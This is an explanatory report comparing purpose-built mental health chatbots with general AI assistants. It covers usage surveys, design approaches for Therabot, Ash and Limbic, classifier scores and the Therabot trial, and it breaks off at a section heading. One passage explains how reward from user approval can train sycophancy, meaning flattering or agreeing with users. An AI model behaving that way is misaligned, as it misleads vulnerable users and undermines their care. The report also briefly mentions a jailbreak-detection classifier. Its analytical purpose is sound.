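# Purpose-built mental health chatbots and general AI assistants used for emotional support

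## How people use chatbots for emotional support

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in text or speech. Millions of people now talk to chatbots about personal troubles. They describe a bad day, ask how to handle a quarrel with a partner, or send messages during a panic attack to get through it. In this report, emotional support means conversation that people seek for comfort, help with coping or personal advice, whether or not they have a mental disorder.

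Some of these conversations happen with general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which their makers offer for any task and with no stated mental health purpose. Others happen with purpose-built systems, whose developers designed the training, the surrounding software or the human supervision for mental health support. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates policy questions for Congress, makes much the same distinction in its *Science & Tech Spotlight: AI Chatbots and Mental Health* of 20 November 2026. Its examples of what purpose-built chatbots provide are lessons about mental health, breathing exercises and support between visits to a counsellor. By that date the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorised no chatbot of either kind for mental health care. Companion chatbots such as Replika are a related category.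 The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes them as products for entertainment, relationships and well-being, and notes that people also use general assistants for company.

### What people ask of them

The simplest use is venting. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 349 Belgians who had used chatbots for this purpose. One respondent wanted only "to talk about sadness and injustice in my life". About one in eight also used a chatbot for companionship or to feel less lonely. A few used it more like a doctor, asking about medication and diagnoses.

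Everyday advice is a larger and less clearly defined use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from separate users. Roughly 6% were requests for personal guidance, meaning "Should I…?" questions. Of those, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Many of these requests, such as questions about credit card debt, are not emotional support in any ordinary sense, so the 6% is a poor measure of how often people bring distress to Claude.

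Other uses come closer to a clinician's work. Sentio University's *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* (2025) quotes respondents to a survey of Americans with mental health conditions. One practised coping tips with a chatbot during panic attacks. Another told a chatbot to "pretend it is a DBT therapist with knowledge of Buddhism" (DBT, dialectical behaviour therapy, teaches skills for managing intense emotions). After a death in the family, a third could reach nobody else at night and talked to a chatbot until morning. One participant credited a chatbot's encouragement with pulling them back from suicide.

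The same person often does several of these things. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for support. Of these, 57% often or very often used it to get through a moment of intense distress, 61% to make sense of a particular event or thought, and 52% as an outlet for ongoing worries. Since a general assistant handles all of these uses alongside tasks like email and homework, its developer cannot know in advance which kind of support a conversation will involve.

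### How many people, and which people

GAO reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. This matches *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), in which the research organisation RAND describes a nationally representative survey of 1,009 people in that age range in November 2025. The survey found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which RAND estimates is 8.2 million people. A similar share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a professional. Among the chatbot users, 43% asked for such advice at least monthly, and 63% had told nobody about it. Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI* (2026) notes that RAND did not separate therapy chatbots from general ones.

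RAND also reports a steep rise, from 13.1% in a similar survey "a year earlier". *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* reports that earlier survey, which ran in February and March 2025, only about nine months before the newer one. It describes a question about feeling sad, angry or nervous, with no mention of stress. Stress is the most ordinary of the four feelings in the newer question, so adding it may account for part of the increase.

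The best available figures for adults are lower. Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults on 17–23 February 2026. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% said they had ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share who use them for emotional support at 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over.

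Surveys of online panels, whose members sign up to answer questionnaires, produce much higher figures. Stade, Tait and colleagues (2025), in *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, found that 24% of their American adults used general-purpose systems for mental health. They thought their sample had too many technology enthusiasts, and after adjusting for that they estimated 13 to 17 million adult users. Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 in October 2025, and 35% said they used AI for mental health concerns in a typical week. Pew found that only 20% of adults under 30, and 13% of those aged 30 to 49, had ever used a chatbot for emotional support, so the younger sample cannot explain the higher figure. Wording probably explains some of the difference, because Ueda and colleagues told respondents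 that "mental health concerns" included personal difficulties. The rest is likely to come from who joins online panels, and Ueda and colleagues warn against treating their sample as nationally representative.

Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found estimates across the literature ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users and settled on about 27%. The five polls that verified who was answering averaged 19%, and the fourteen that did not, or did not say, averaged 35.8%. The 3% estimate appears to confuse conversations with users, since it traces back to an earlier Anthropic study in which 2.9% of conversations with Claude were emotional. Someone who writes code with Claude every day and confides in it once a month uses it for emotional support, but very few of their conversations are emotional.

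Bodner and colleagues list a poll by the health policy organisation KFF, which questioned 1,343 US adults within days of Pew's survey and put use for "mental health or emotional well-being" at 16%. The sensible range for American adults in early 2026 is probably from Pew's 10% to KFF's 16%. British figures also vary. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites an estimate that 8% of UK adults use AI weekly for emotional purposes, while Bodner and colleagues list a British survey in which 37% used it for mental health.

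People who are unwell use chatbots more heavily for emotional support. Ueda and colleagues found that respondents with marked symptoms of depression or anxiety were more likely to use AI for support, and that those with suicidal thoughts were more likely to be heavy users. In the Sentio survey of 499 US adults in February 2025, published as *Large language models as mental health resources* (Rousmaniere, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 48.7% used chatbots for mental health support. All respondents had an ongoing mental health condition and already used this kind of AI, so little can be inferred about other people. Of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed, 51.5% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. That study included only people who used AI for support, so it cannot show how common such use is, but it offers evidence on why people in serious trouble do so.

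Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support, but more of them say chatbots hurt than help people who use them for loneliness. In a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 US adults, 49% of those under 30 said hurt and 23% said help, according to *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*.

### Why they turn to software

The usual explanation for why people turn to chatbots for emotional support is that they cannot get a therapist. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) cites a shortage of providers, poor insurance coverage and growing loneliness, while chatbots are cheap and easy to reach. There is good evidence for this explanation. Users surveyed by Stade and colleagues reported trouble getting treatment, particularly because of cost and insurance. In the Sentio survey,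 90% named accessibility as a main motive and 70% named affordability. Anthropic found that some people tell Claude outright that they could not reach or afford a professional.

Varadarajan and colleagues got a different answer. The most common reason in their survey, given by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Cost was a reason for 30.7% and waiting times for 29.2%. Only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so many respondents had someone but chose not to burden them. About a fifth were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One of them looks after a husband with Alzheimer's disease, who would have nobody to watch him if the respondent went into hospital.

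Part of the disagreement may come from the answer options. Varadarajan and colleagues listed being a burden as a reason after seeing it in Reddit posts about AI and distress. Bernaerts and colleagues did not list it, and only six of their 349 respondents wrote in that they did not want to bother anyone. Their most common answer was constant availability, chosen by 63% of the students and 70% of the general sample. The two studies' samples also differ, with the American one far more unwell, but people mostly choose from the answers listed, so surveys without the burden option could easily miss that motive.

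Many of these users are also receiving professional care or have received it in the past. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 71.3% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. More than three-quarters of the general Belgian sample had a therapist or had had one, and of those in treatment at the time, 64% had not told their therapist about the chatbot. Among people in the survey by Ueda and colleagues who had ever seen a professional, 28% thought they had gone less often since they started using AI, but this figure relies on recollection and cannot show that the chatbot was the cause. A lack of therapists therefore explains only part of the demand. Even if there were more therapists, people would still want to talk to something that does not worry, judge or call an ambulance.

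### From scripts to language models

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist, mostly turned the user's statements back into questions. The first mental health chatbots that the public could download, such as Woebot and Wysa, were more elaborate but still ran largely on scripts. The user taps a button or types a sentence, the program matches it to a category, and a decision tree selects a reply that people wrote beforehand. The program is predictable because it can send only approved messages, but a user whose problem fits none of the categories gets a reply meant for a different problem.

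Woebot's scripts came from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment that teaches people to notice unhelpful thoughts, test them against the evidence and change habits that prolong low mood or fear. A student who thinks "I failed one exam, so I'll fail the degree" learns to write the thought down, look for evidence on both sides and try a more accurate version. Early developers chose CBT in large part because its steps are regular enough to script. In 2017 Kathleen Fitzpatrick, Alison Darcy and Molly Vierhile published a trial with 70 young adults, who got either two weeks of Woebot or an e-book about depression. Depression fell further in the Woebot group. The study was small and short, but it became the standard reference for the idea that a program could deliver therapy exercises by chat. Woebot's maker shut the app down in June 2025.

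By then the public had moved to chatbots built on language models, which ChatGPT brought to a general audience in November 2022. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes a reply by predicting a fragment of a word at a time. Because no one writes the replies in advance, the model can respond to almost anything, including problems no scriptwriter thought of, but no one has checked a reply before the user reads it.

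Developers commonly steer these models through fine-tuning or a system prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, such as several thousand well-conducted counselling exchanges, to change how it tends to reply. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message, such as "keep answers short, and give a crisis line if the user mentions suicide", without changing the model itself. Purpose-built systems and general assistants may use either method or both.

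Many users never chose a mental health product. When Bernaerts and colleagues offered respondents a list of reasons for using a chatbot for emotional support, 29% of the students and 38% of the general sample selected that they used chatbots for everything, including this. ChatGPT was used by 96% of the students and 87% of the general sample. No respondent named Woebot or Wysa, but neither is available in Dutch, which may fully explain their absence.

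### How researchers measure whether a chatbot helps

In every survey above, most users who rated the help they got rated it well. This is weak evidence that the chatbots helped, because people tend to seek support when they feel worst, and many would feel better a month later without any help. A randomised trial deals with this by assigning people at random either to a group that gets the chatbot or to a control group that gets something else or nothing. The groups start out alike on average, so any later difference beyond what chance would produce is due to the chatbot.

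How much a program appears to help depends heavily on the control group. In the Woebot trial, the control group received an e-book, a modest alternative that still gave people something to do. Many trials use a waitlist instead, whose members get the treatment only after the comparison ends. They know they are getting nothing for now, so a gain over a waitlist combines the program's own effect with the improvement people get from any attention or hope.

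Most of the scores come from two short questionnaires. The PHQ-9 asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks, and is scored from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 does the same for seven symptoms of anxiety, and is scored from 0 to 21. On both, a higher score means worse symptoms.

To compare results across trials and scales, researchers convert them into an effect size, written *d*: the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. Suppose the chatbot group ends on a mean PHQ-9 score of 9, the control group on 12, and the standard deviation is 6. Then

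$$d = \frac{12 - 9}{6} = 0.5$$

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means the average person in the chatbot group does better than about 69% of the control group. That person may still be unwell. A PHQ-9 score of 9, for example, is at the top of the range that clinicians call mild depression.

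## What makes a system purpose-built

Developers of mental health chatbots call their products purpose-built to set them apart from general assistants. The most exact definition comes from Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*. Three of the four authors list Slingshot AI, the company behind a support app called Ash, as an affiliation. A purpose-built system, as they define it, meets at least three conditions:

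1. Developers have changed the underlying model's training to address mental health.
2. The software around the model has guardrails specific to mental health, and developers ran targeted tests before release.
3. In reinforcement learning, the reward reflects health improvement and clinical appropriateness, either alongside or in place of how much people use the product and how satisfied they are.

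In reinforcement learning, a model writes many replies, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the scores come from users' approval, the model can learn sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users even when that makes its replies less accurate or less helpful. Someone who writes that everyone at work is against them may well approve of a reply that agrees, while a clinician would probably give the same reply a low score.

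The Society for Digital Mental Health's *Responsible Integration of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2026) sets slightly different criteria from Slingshot's: data from the field, clinical expertise, safety-oriented design and clear boundaries around appropriate use. Slingshot's list omits boundaries.

Researchers often use the term more loosely. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of purpose-built chatbots. Twelve reported fine-tuning, nine reported prompt engineering, and some reported both. HopeBot, which screens people for depression with the PHQ-9, is GPT-3.5 with instructions about question order and scoring, so it does not meet Slingshot's first condition. One fine-tuned system was trained on 80 annotated counselling cases and another on 56,000 question-and-answer pairs.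 Slingshot's definition sets no minimum amount of training data.

Under the broad definition, a system is purpose-built if either its software or its supervision was designed for mental health. This definition works better for comparing products because the strict one would exclude ChatMind and Limbic, which researchers have tested in randomised trials.

### From prompts to pretraining

The cheapest way to build a mental health chatbot is to write instructions for someone else's general model. ChatMind, the app that Kuta, Novak and colleagues tested in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, works largely this way. It offers solution-focused brief therapy, a short, goal-focused treatment. In sessions of roughly 10 or 30 minutes, the chatbot asks about the problem and what the person expects, then guides them towards a solution or a small first step.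 The app also detects references to suicide or self-harm and redirects users to national helplines. Kuta and colleagues write that the chatbot "was trained" to deliver this therapy, but their description of the app mentions only prompt engineering and a "specialized architecture". In a product description, "trained" doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed the model.

Some developers add retrieval, in which the program searches a library of approved documents for passages close in meaning to the user's message and puts them in the prompt. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, a generative version of Woebot answered from a curated library in this way, and its language model filled in only when the library had no adequate answer.

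Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the development of Therabot at Dartmouth College, told Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now* that prompting is probably the least effective way to get evidence-based replies. He has an interest in defending a competing method, but he has also gotten the training wrong himself, as he recounts in Depresh Mode's *Ep. 209 Nicholas Jacobson* (2025).

His team began in 2019 by training a model on posts from online peer-support forums, partly because research had linked such forums to better mental health. When someone told the model that they were depressed and asked what to do, it replied, roughly, that it felt depressed every day, could not get out of bed and wanted its life to be over. The team then tried training on videos made for trainee psychotherapists. The model answered "Mm-hm", and within about five exchanges it attributed the user's problems to their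 relationship with their mother, although the user had not mentioned her. Only about one reply in ten was both personalised and acceptable.

Both models had learned from data in which the most likely next message was seldom helpful. On forums, people who reply to a post saying "I'm depressed" are often depressed too, and therapists spend much of a session making encouraging sounds.

So the team wrote its own data. Experts wrote dialogues with a patient's message and the best reply they could devise, and a second expert reviewed each dialogue before it entered the training set. More than 100 people spent over 100,000 hours on the work. About six months before ChatGPT's release, roughly nine in ten replies met the team's standard. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe the training data as transcripts of CBT sessions, but that appears to be a mistake. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled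 Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the minutes of an advisory committee meeting, supports Jacobson's account that experts wrote the material and that transcripts had failed. In MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025), Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association specifically praised the experts' involvement.

The version of Therabot in the team's trial still used general models underneath, the openly available Falcon and Llama 2. The team fine-tuned them with low-rank adaptation, which freezes a model's original weights (the numbers that determine its output) and trains a much smaller set of additional ones.

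Ash's developers went back to real therapy conversations, on a far larger scale. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, report that more than 100,000 hours of anonymised mental health transcripts were included in pretraining, the first stage, when a model learns to predict text. The developers then fine-tuned the model with clinicians' annotations. The training data covered several schools of therapy, from CBT to psychodynamic treatment. Transcripts may have worked here, after failing for Therabot, because the annotations gave the model a way to learn which replies to copy. Better base models may also have helped.

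At 150 words a minute, 100,000 hours of speech is about 900 million words. Llama 2 was trained on about two trillion word fragments. Ash is therefore almost certainly built on a general model too, with psychotherapy training added.

Nancy, a chatbot tested on Mandarin-speaking adults, runs on PsyLLM. *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes PsyLLM as a model specific to psychological counselling. Developers can adapt such a model once and build several products on it. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a model with nearly the same name, Psy-LLM, whose developers further trained two Chinese language models on mental health web pages and 56,000 question-and-answer pairs that psychologists had verified. Despite the similar name, Nancy may not use this model.

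The company Limbic adds a clinical layer to an unmodified language model. This software checks messages for risk, steers the model's reply and checks the reply before sending it. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) tested the layer with GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. The models varied in quality on their own but performed about equally well with the layer, which suggests that Limbic's ability to provide therapy comes mostly from the layer rather than the language model.

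### One message, two designs

Suppose a user writes, "I've stopped going to my sister's on Sundays. They have more fun without me." The user may be feeling a little low, or may have begun to think that their own death would make the family better off.

A description of Limbic's software in Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical...* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies get medical software authorised, makes it possible to follow the message through the layer:

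1. A risk classifier, a program that sorts messages by whether they show danger, reads the message. If it finds risk, the layer sends the patient to a human and the language model never answers.
2. If it finds none, other programs infer the patient's state. Here they might register withdrawal from other people and a belief about being unwanted.
3. A decision tree based on a CBT manual selects a technique, such as examining the evidence for the belief. The layer combines the message, the clinical context and the technique into a tightly constrained prompt.
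4. The general model drafts a reply, perhaps asking what happened on the last Sunday visit.
5. Further programs check whether the draft is safe and clinically valid and whether the model followed its instructions. Only then does the patient get the reply.

These steps run in sequence, so if the first one fails to detect that a person is suicidal, that person can keep talking to the model. The output checks still apply, and in Limbic's American telephone service, a clinician supervises every patient.

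*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems in Ash that process the user's message in parallel. One is the conversational model, which its developers trained to recognise suicide risk. It writes the reply and decides whether to include a crisis line. The other is a classifier that receives the user's text but has no access to the model's replies or internal state. Its first stage, which is fast and deliberately oversensitive, converts the message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with patterns learned from real usage. A slower language model then checks the messages this stage flags and discards the false alarms.

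If the classifier confirms a risk of suicide, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, and Ash enters a mode in which its replies are monitored more closely for up to five turns. The conversational model doesn't control the banner, so the banner may appear above a reply that calmly discusses the Sunday visits. This can look odd, but it is useful when the model has misread the message. Ash offers no help to someone at risk only if both systems miss the danger. They may still miss the same messages, since indirect wording is hard for both.

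When a patient is at risk, Limbic hands them over to a person, while Ash can continue the conversation and Therabot does continue it. Therabot's classifiers distinguish, for example, a stated wish to die soon from thoughts of death with no intent to act. An alert makes a red crisis button flash in the app and pages the research team. Jacobson told Hepburn that he would rather not withhold Therabot from people in danger, because some of them may not accept help from anyone else.

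### Limbic's component scores

Innolitics lists the published results for each part of Limbic's layer. The data sets appear to include examples the developers used for tuning as well as testing.

| Component | Task | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk detection | Flag suicidal thoughts or risk of abuse to others | 2,626 | F1 = 0.69 |
| Sensitive topics | Recognise 18 topics that need care | 284 | F1 = 0.63 |
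| Jailbreak detection | Flag attempts to get round the rules, and off-topic talk | 546 | F1 = 0.84 |
| Problem list | Identify problems and what to discuss next | 6,457 | F1 = 0.75 |
| State inference | Detect 16 thoughts, feelings and behaviours relevant to CBT | 11,371 | F1 = 0.78 |
| Intervention selection | Choose a technique with a hand-tuned decision tree | n/a | n/a |
| Intervention delivery | Gather source material for the reply | 1,364 | Accuracy = 96% |
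| Safety output | Flag replies that are harmful or break medical device rules | 1,400 | F1 = 0.73 |
| Therapy adherence | Judge whether the reply continues the treatment | 26,000 | F1 = 0.59 |
| Recovery | Judge whether the reply improves symptoms more than average | 3,400 | F1 = 0.61 |

An F1 score combines recall, the share of risky messages that the classifier flags, and precision, the share of flagged messages that are risky.

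$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If precision and recall are equal, an F1 score of 0.69 means that the classifier misses 31 of every 100 risky messages and that 31% of its alarms are false. But a classifier with 95% recall and 54% precision would have the same score, and it would miss only five in 100 while raising many false alarms. So would one with 55% recall and 93% precision, which would miss 45. The lowest recall compatible with 0.69 is about 53%. The difference matters for suicide risk because a missed message may lead to a death, whereas a false alarm takes up some of a clinician's time. A hospital choosing a system would therefore need the recall figure, which can't be worked out from F1 alone. If risky messages are rarer in live use than in testing, precision is also likely to be lower.

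Limbic's recovery score of 0.61 looks weak. If half the test replies were above average, a program that always answered "above average" would score 0.67. If the figure averages the results for both answers, though, 0.61 is somewhat better than guessing. Predicting which single reply will make a patient better is probably close to impossible.

### Hard cases

Telling ChatGPT to act as a CBT therapist can make the conversation more like therapy, but ChatGPT is still a general assistant. In *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy*, researchers gave a model a therapist persona, explanations of CBT techniques and a list of preferred behaviours. It asked more relevant questions and offered fewer solutions than a model without these instructions, and it paused when a patient had trouble engaging. ChatMind relies on the same kind of change. But a user who types such instructions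 into ChatGPT gets no added crisis detector or fixed session, and can cancel them with the next message. If a company put the same instructions behind an app with a crisis detector, the app would be purpose-built under the broad definition but not the strict one.

Slingshot's definition has more trouble with a general assistant whose crisis behaviour clinicians helped to write. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that more than 170 mental health experts had helped it improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. Such work can change a model's training, add tests before release and reward clinically appropriate replies. The third condition allows these rewards "in addition to" rewards for user satisfaction, so a general assistant could meet all three conditions, at least in part. ChatGPT falls outside the category because OpenAI offers it for general use. Slingshot's definition would therefore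 be better with the boundaries in the Society for Digital Mental Health's version, which help to exclude general assistants.

Clinicians' involvement also does not guarantee consistent responses. When Hepburn tested general assistants months apart, their guardrails had changed. A remark such as "I don't want to be here anymore" sometimes triggered them, but at other times only direct wording did.

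Among wellness apps that run on a general model, some have a real clinical design, and others may have little more than a friendly name and a short prompt. Buyers usually cannot tell which kind they are getting. Candido, a psychiatrist who was not involved in Therabot, praised its clinical grounding to Valley News (2026) but said that for most apps "there's no way of knowing" whether they follow any method of therapy.

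Calling a product a "wellness" tool also doesn't establish whether it is purpose-built, since the word describes how a company presents the product and says little about how developers built it. At the FDA committee meeting, Slingshot's Thomas Hull presented Ash as a low-risk wellness tool for stress and relationship problems. Hull and colleagues studied the same app in people with at least moderate depression or anxiety scores and reported that their symptoms fell. Ash therefore meets the strictest available definition of purpose-built, even though its maker asks regulators to treat it as a wellness product. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research objected at the meeting that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis, however the product is labeled.

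These cases are better described as a range than as two categories. An unmodified general assistant is at one end, and a system with its own training data, tested safeguards and clinicians monitoring every patient is near the other. ChatMind is somewhere in the middle. A single product can also move along the range during use. According to Rollwage and colleagues, the layer in Limbic's app does very little during open conversation and the most during structured therapy sessions, so a user who is chatting freely gets something close to the model without the layer.

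### Differences that remain

The reward used in training may be the most important difference, and it is the hardest for outsiders to check. Hull and colleagues and Stamatis and colleagues describe Ash's training as pretraining followed by fine-tuning on experts' annotations, and neither stage uses a reward. It is also hard to reward a model for improving users' health. The median user in the study by Van Swearingen and colleagues sent 510 messages in four weeks, and a better questionnaire score at the end doesn't show which replies helped. Developers therefore have to score replies on something they can measure sooner, such as a clinician's judgement, and hope that it tracks health.

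Usage would be a poor substitute. In the same study, after adjustment for users' starting scores, days, sessions and minutes of use each explained only about 1% of the remaining differences in users' life satisfaction, sleep and other daily functioning later on. The number of messages predicted none of these outcomes, so a developer would have little reason to expect that training a chatbot to keep people typing would help them get better.

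Human supervision is easier to verify, but it varies widely among purpose-built systems. During Therabot's trial, staff monitored every message in near real time. Jacobson plans to rely more on classifiers in later trials, because nobody could read every message from a large number of users. In Hull and colleagues' study of Ash, clinicians reviewed the 76 sessions that the software had flagged, about 1% of the total. Olisaeloka and colleagues found little human oversight across the chatbots in their review, so many purpose-built systems get no more supervision from clinicians than ChatGPT does.

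A fixed scope lets a developer decide whom the product is for and test it on those people. Limbic's telephone service excludes anyone with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or an eating disorder. A general assistant talks with people who have any of these problems, which often come up in the middle of a conversation about something else. But patients' problems usually extend beyond a narrow scope. Jacobson gives the example of someone who drinks at parties to cope with social anxiety and needs treatment for both together. He trained Therabot broadly for that reason, which makes it more useful to such a patient but harder to test.

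Accountability is the least settled of the four. At the FDA meeting, committee member Dr Clarkson asked whether developers, clinicians or patients would be responsible once such tools reached the market. Jacobson answered that the developer should bear most of the responsibility when a tool directly causes harm, but that misuse complicates the matter. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said that liability usually falls on whoever deploys the software, because technology companies have no equivalent of the malpractice system. In Limbic's telephone service, the company's own clinic employs the licensed clinicians who supervise patients, so a patient who is harmed can at least identify who was responsible for their care. Someone who downloads a wellness app has no such clinician, even if the app's developers trained it on therapy and tested it carefully.

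## Trials of purpose-built chatbots

Therapy training and careful supervision don't establish that a chatbot helps anyone. To show that one treats depression, researchers have to enrol people with depression, randomly assign some to the chatbot and the rest to something that offers as much attention and hope, and follow both groups long enough to see whether any benefit lasts. Ideally, a team with no stake in the product then repeats the trial. Each trial so far has done only part of this.

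### The Therabot trial

Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot in March 2025. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most rigorous trial to date.

The Therabot trial had 210 participants, of whom 106 got Therabot and 104 went on a waitlist. The total is often misreported as 106, including in the university's own announcement, Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), which later mentions the 104 controls. Psychiatric News (2025) has the correct figures.

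Dartmouth also describes the participants as people with a diagnosis, but they qualified through questionnaires, according to Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression Anxiety and Eating Disorders*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. A high score is good evidence of depression, but a clinician might find bereavement or a thyroid problem behind the same answers. The eating disorder group was at high risk but did not yet have an established disorder, so *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a 2026 review, treats the group's result as evidence about prevention.

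Among the participants, 142 met the criteria for depression, 116 for generalised anxiety and 89 for eating disorder risk, and many had more than one of these problems. The app prompted the Therabot group to talk to it every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. Seven people dropped out of the trial, unusually few for an app study.

National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal of the paper, gives these results:

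| Condition | Measure | After four weeks | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Average fall in PHQ-9 score | 6.1 points with Therabot, 2.6 on the waitlist | 7.9 points with Therabot, 4.2 on the waitlist |
| Generalised anxiety | *d* on the GAD-Q-IV, an anxiety questionnaire | 0.84 (95% interval 0.38 to 1.30) | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Eating disorder risk | *d* on the Weight Concerns Scale | 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

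The average Therabot user's PHQ-9 score fell by more than five points, the drop usually considered clinically meaningful. But people on the waitlist improved too. Because participants were randomly assigned, researchers can credit Therabot with the difference between the groups, which was 3.5 points at four weeks and 3.7 at eight. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of the changes, about 6, gives a *d* of roughly 0.6. The published values for the other two conditions may use a different standard deviation, so they don't show that Therabot works better for anxiety than for depression. The eating disorder result at eight weeks is very imprecise, with an interval that runs from almost no effect to a very large one.

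Dartmouth's announcement instead reports reductions of 51% in depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These are before-and-after changes in the Therabot group alone. If the group's 7.9-point fall in depression score was a 51% reduction, its starting score was about 15.5 on the PHQ-9. A waitlist group with the same starting score would have improved by about 27% without treatment.

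Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary from the Dartmouth centre where Jacobson works, reports that 95% of the treated group talked to Therabot. They sent an average of 260 messages over about six hours, although one person sent a single message and another sent 1,557. They rated their working alliance with it, meaning the bond with a therapist and agreement on goals and tasks, at 3.59 out of 5, which is similar to ratings from ordinary outpatient therapy. This shows that people can feel they are working towards something with a chatbot. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot works, since people who already feel better have reason to rate it generously.

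Staff read Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, even though the researchers had tried to exclude people with active suicidality. They also contacted participants 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as one that gave medical advice. The treated group sent about 26,000 messages, so if Therabot answered each one once, staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000. At that rate, a million users writing as much as these participants did would get about 130,000 such replies, too many for staff to follow up individually. The trial therefore tested Therabot under staff supervision. Heinz said at the time that no generative system was ready to work in mental health on its own.

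### What a waitlist comparison shows

Suppose a woman joins the trial in the worst week of a bad winter, when she scores 17 on the PHQ-9. Two months later her score will probably be lower whichever group she is in, partly because of natural recovery and partly because of regression to the mean, in which a measurement taken near someone's worst is usually followed by one closer to their usual state. A waitlist control group accounts for both effects because they affect both groups equally.

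The waitlist comparison in the Therabot trial doesn't control for the attention and hope that come with getting the chatbot. People on the waitlist may also be disappointed, or may put off looking for a therapist because they expect to get Therabot later. These effects can widen the gap in self-rated mood between the groups, even if the chatbot's therapy does nothing. Heinz and colleagues tried to give both groups similar contact with the research team, as National Elf Service notes, but participants still knew whether they had the app. The registry entry lists the trial as single-blind, which can't help much when participants score their own symptoms.

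The trial is good evidence that using Therabot with staff monitoring is better than being on a waitlist. It can't show that the expert-written therapy dialogues mattered, or that Therabot would work better than a friendly chatbot that asked people every day about books and films, which would be a much harder test. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health wants future trials to include an active control group and a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy. Members of the FDA's advisory committee have also asked for stronger comparators.

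Jacobson went further in Dartmouth's announcement, calling the results comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy". He may be right, but the trial didn't assign any participants to a therapist, so the comparison relies on other trials, which had different patients and often different control groups.

Results from older chatbots give some reason for caution. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that the first Woebot trial found an effect size of about 0.44 for depression and no difference in anxiety between the groups. A 2024 meta-analysis of 18 randomised trials with 3,477 people, cited by Suhas and colleagues, found average effects of only 0.26 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. Benefits peaked at about eight weeks, and there was no substantial effect by three months. Given the date, most of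 those trials probably tested scripted chatbots, and Therabot may well do better. But its final measurement came at eight weeks, about when the older chatbots' benefits peaked.

### Limbic Care and the value of engagement

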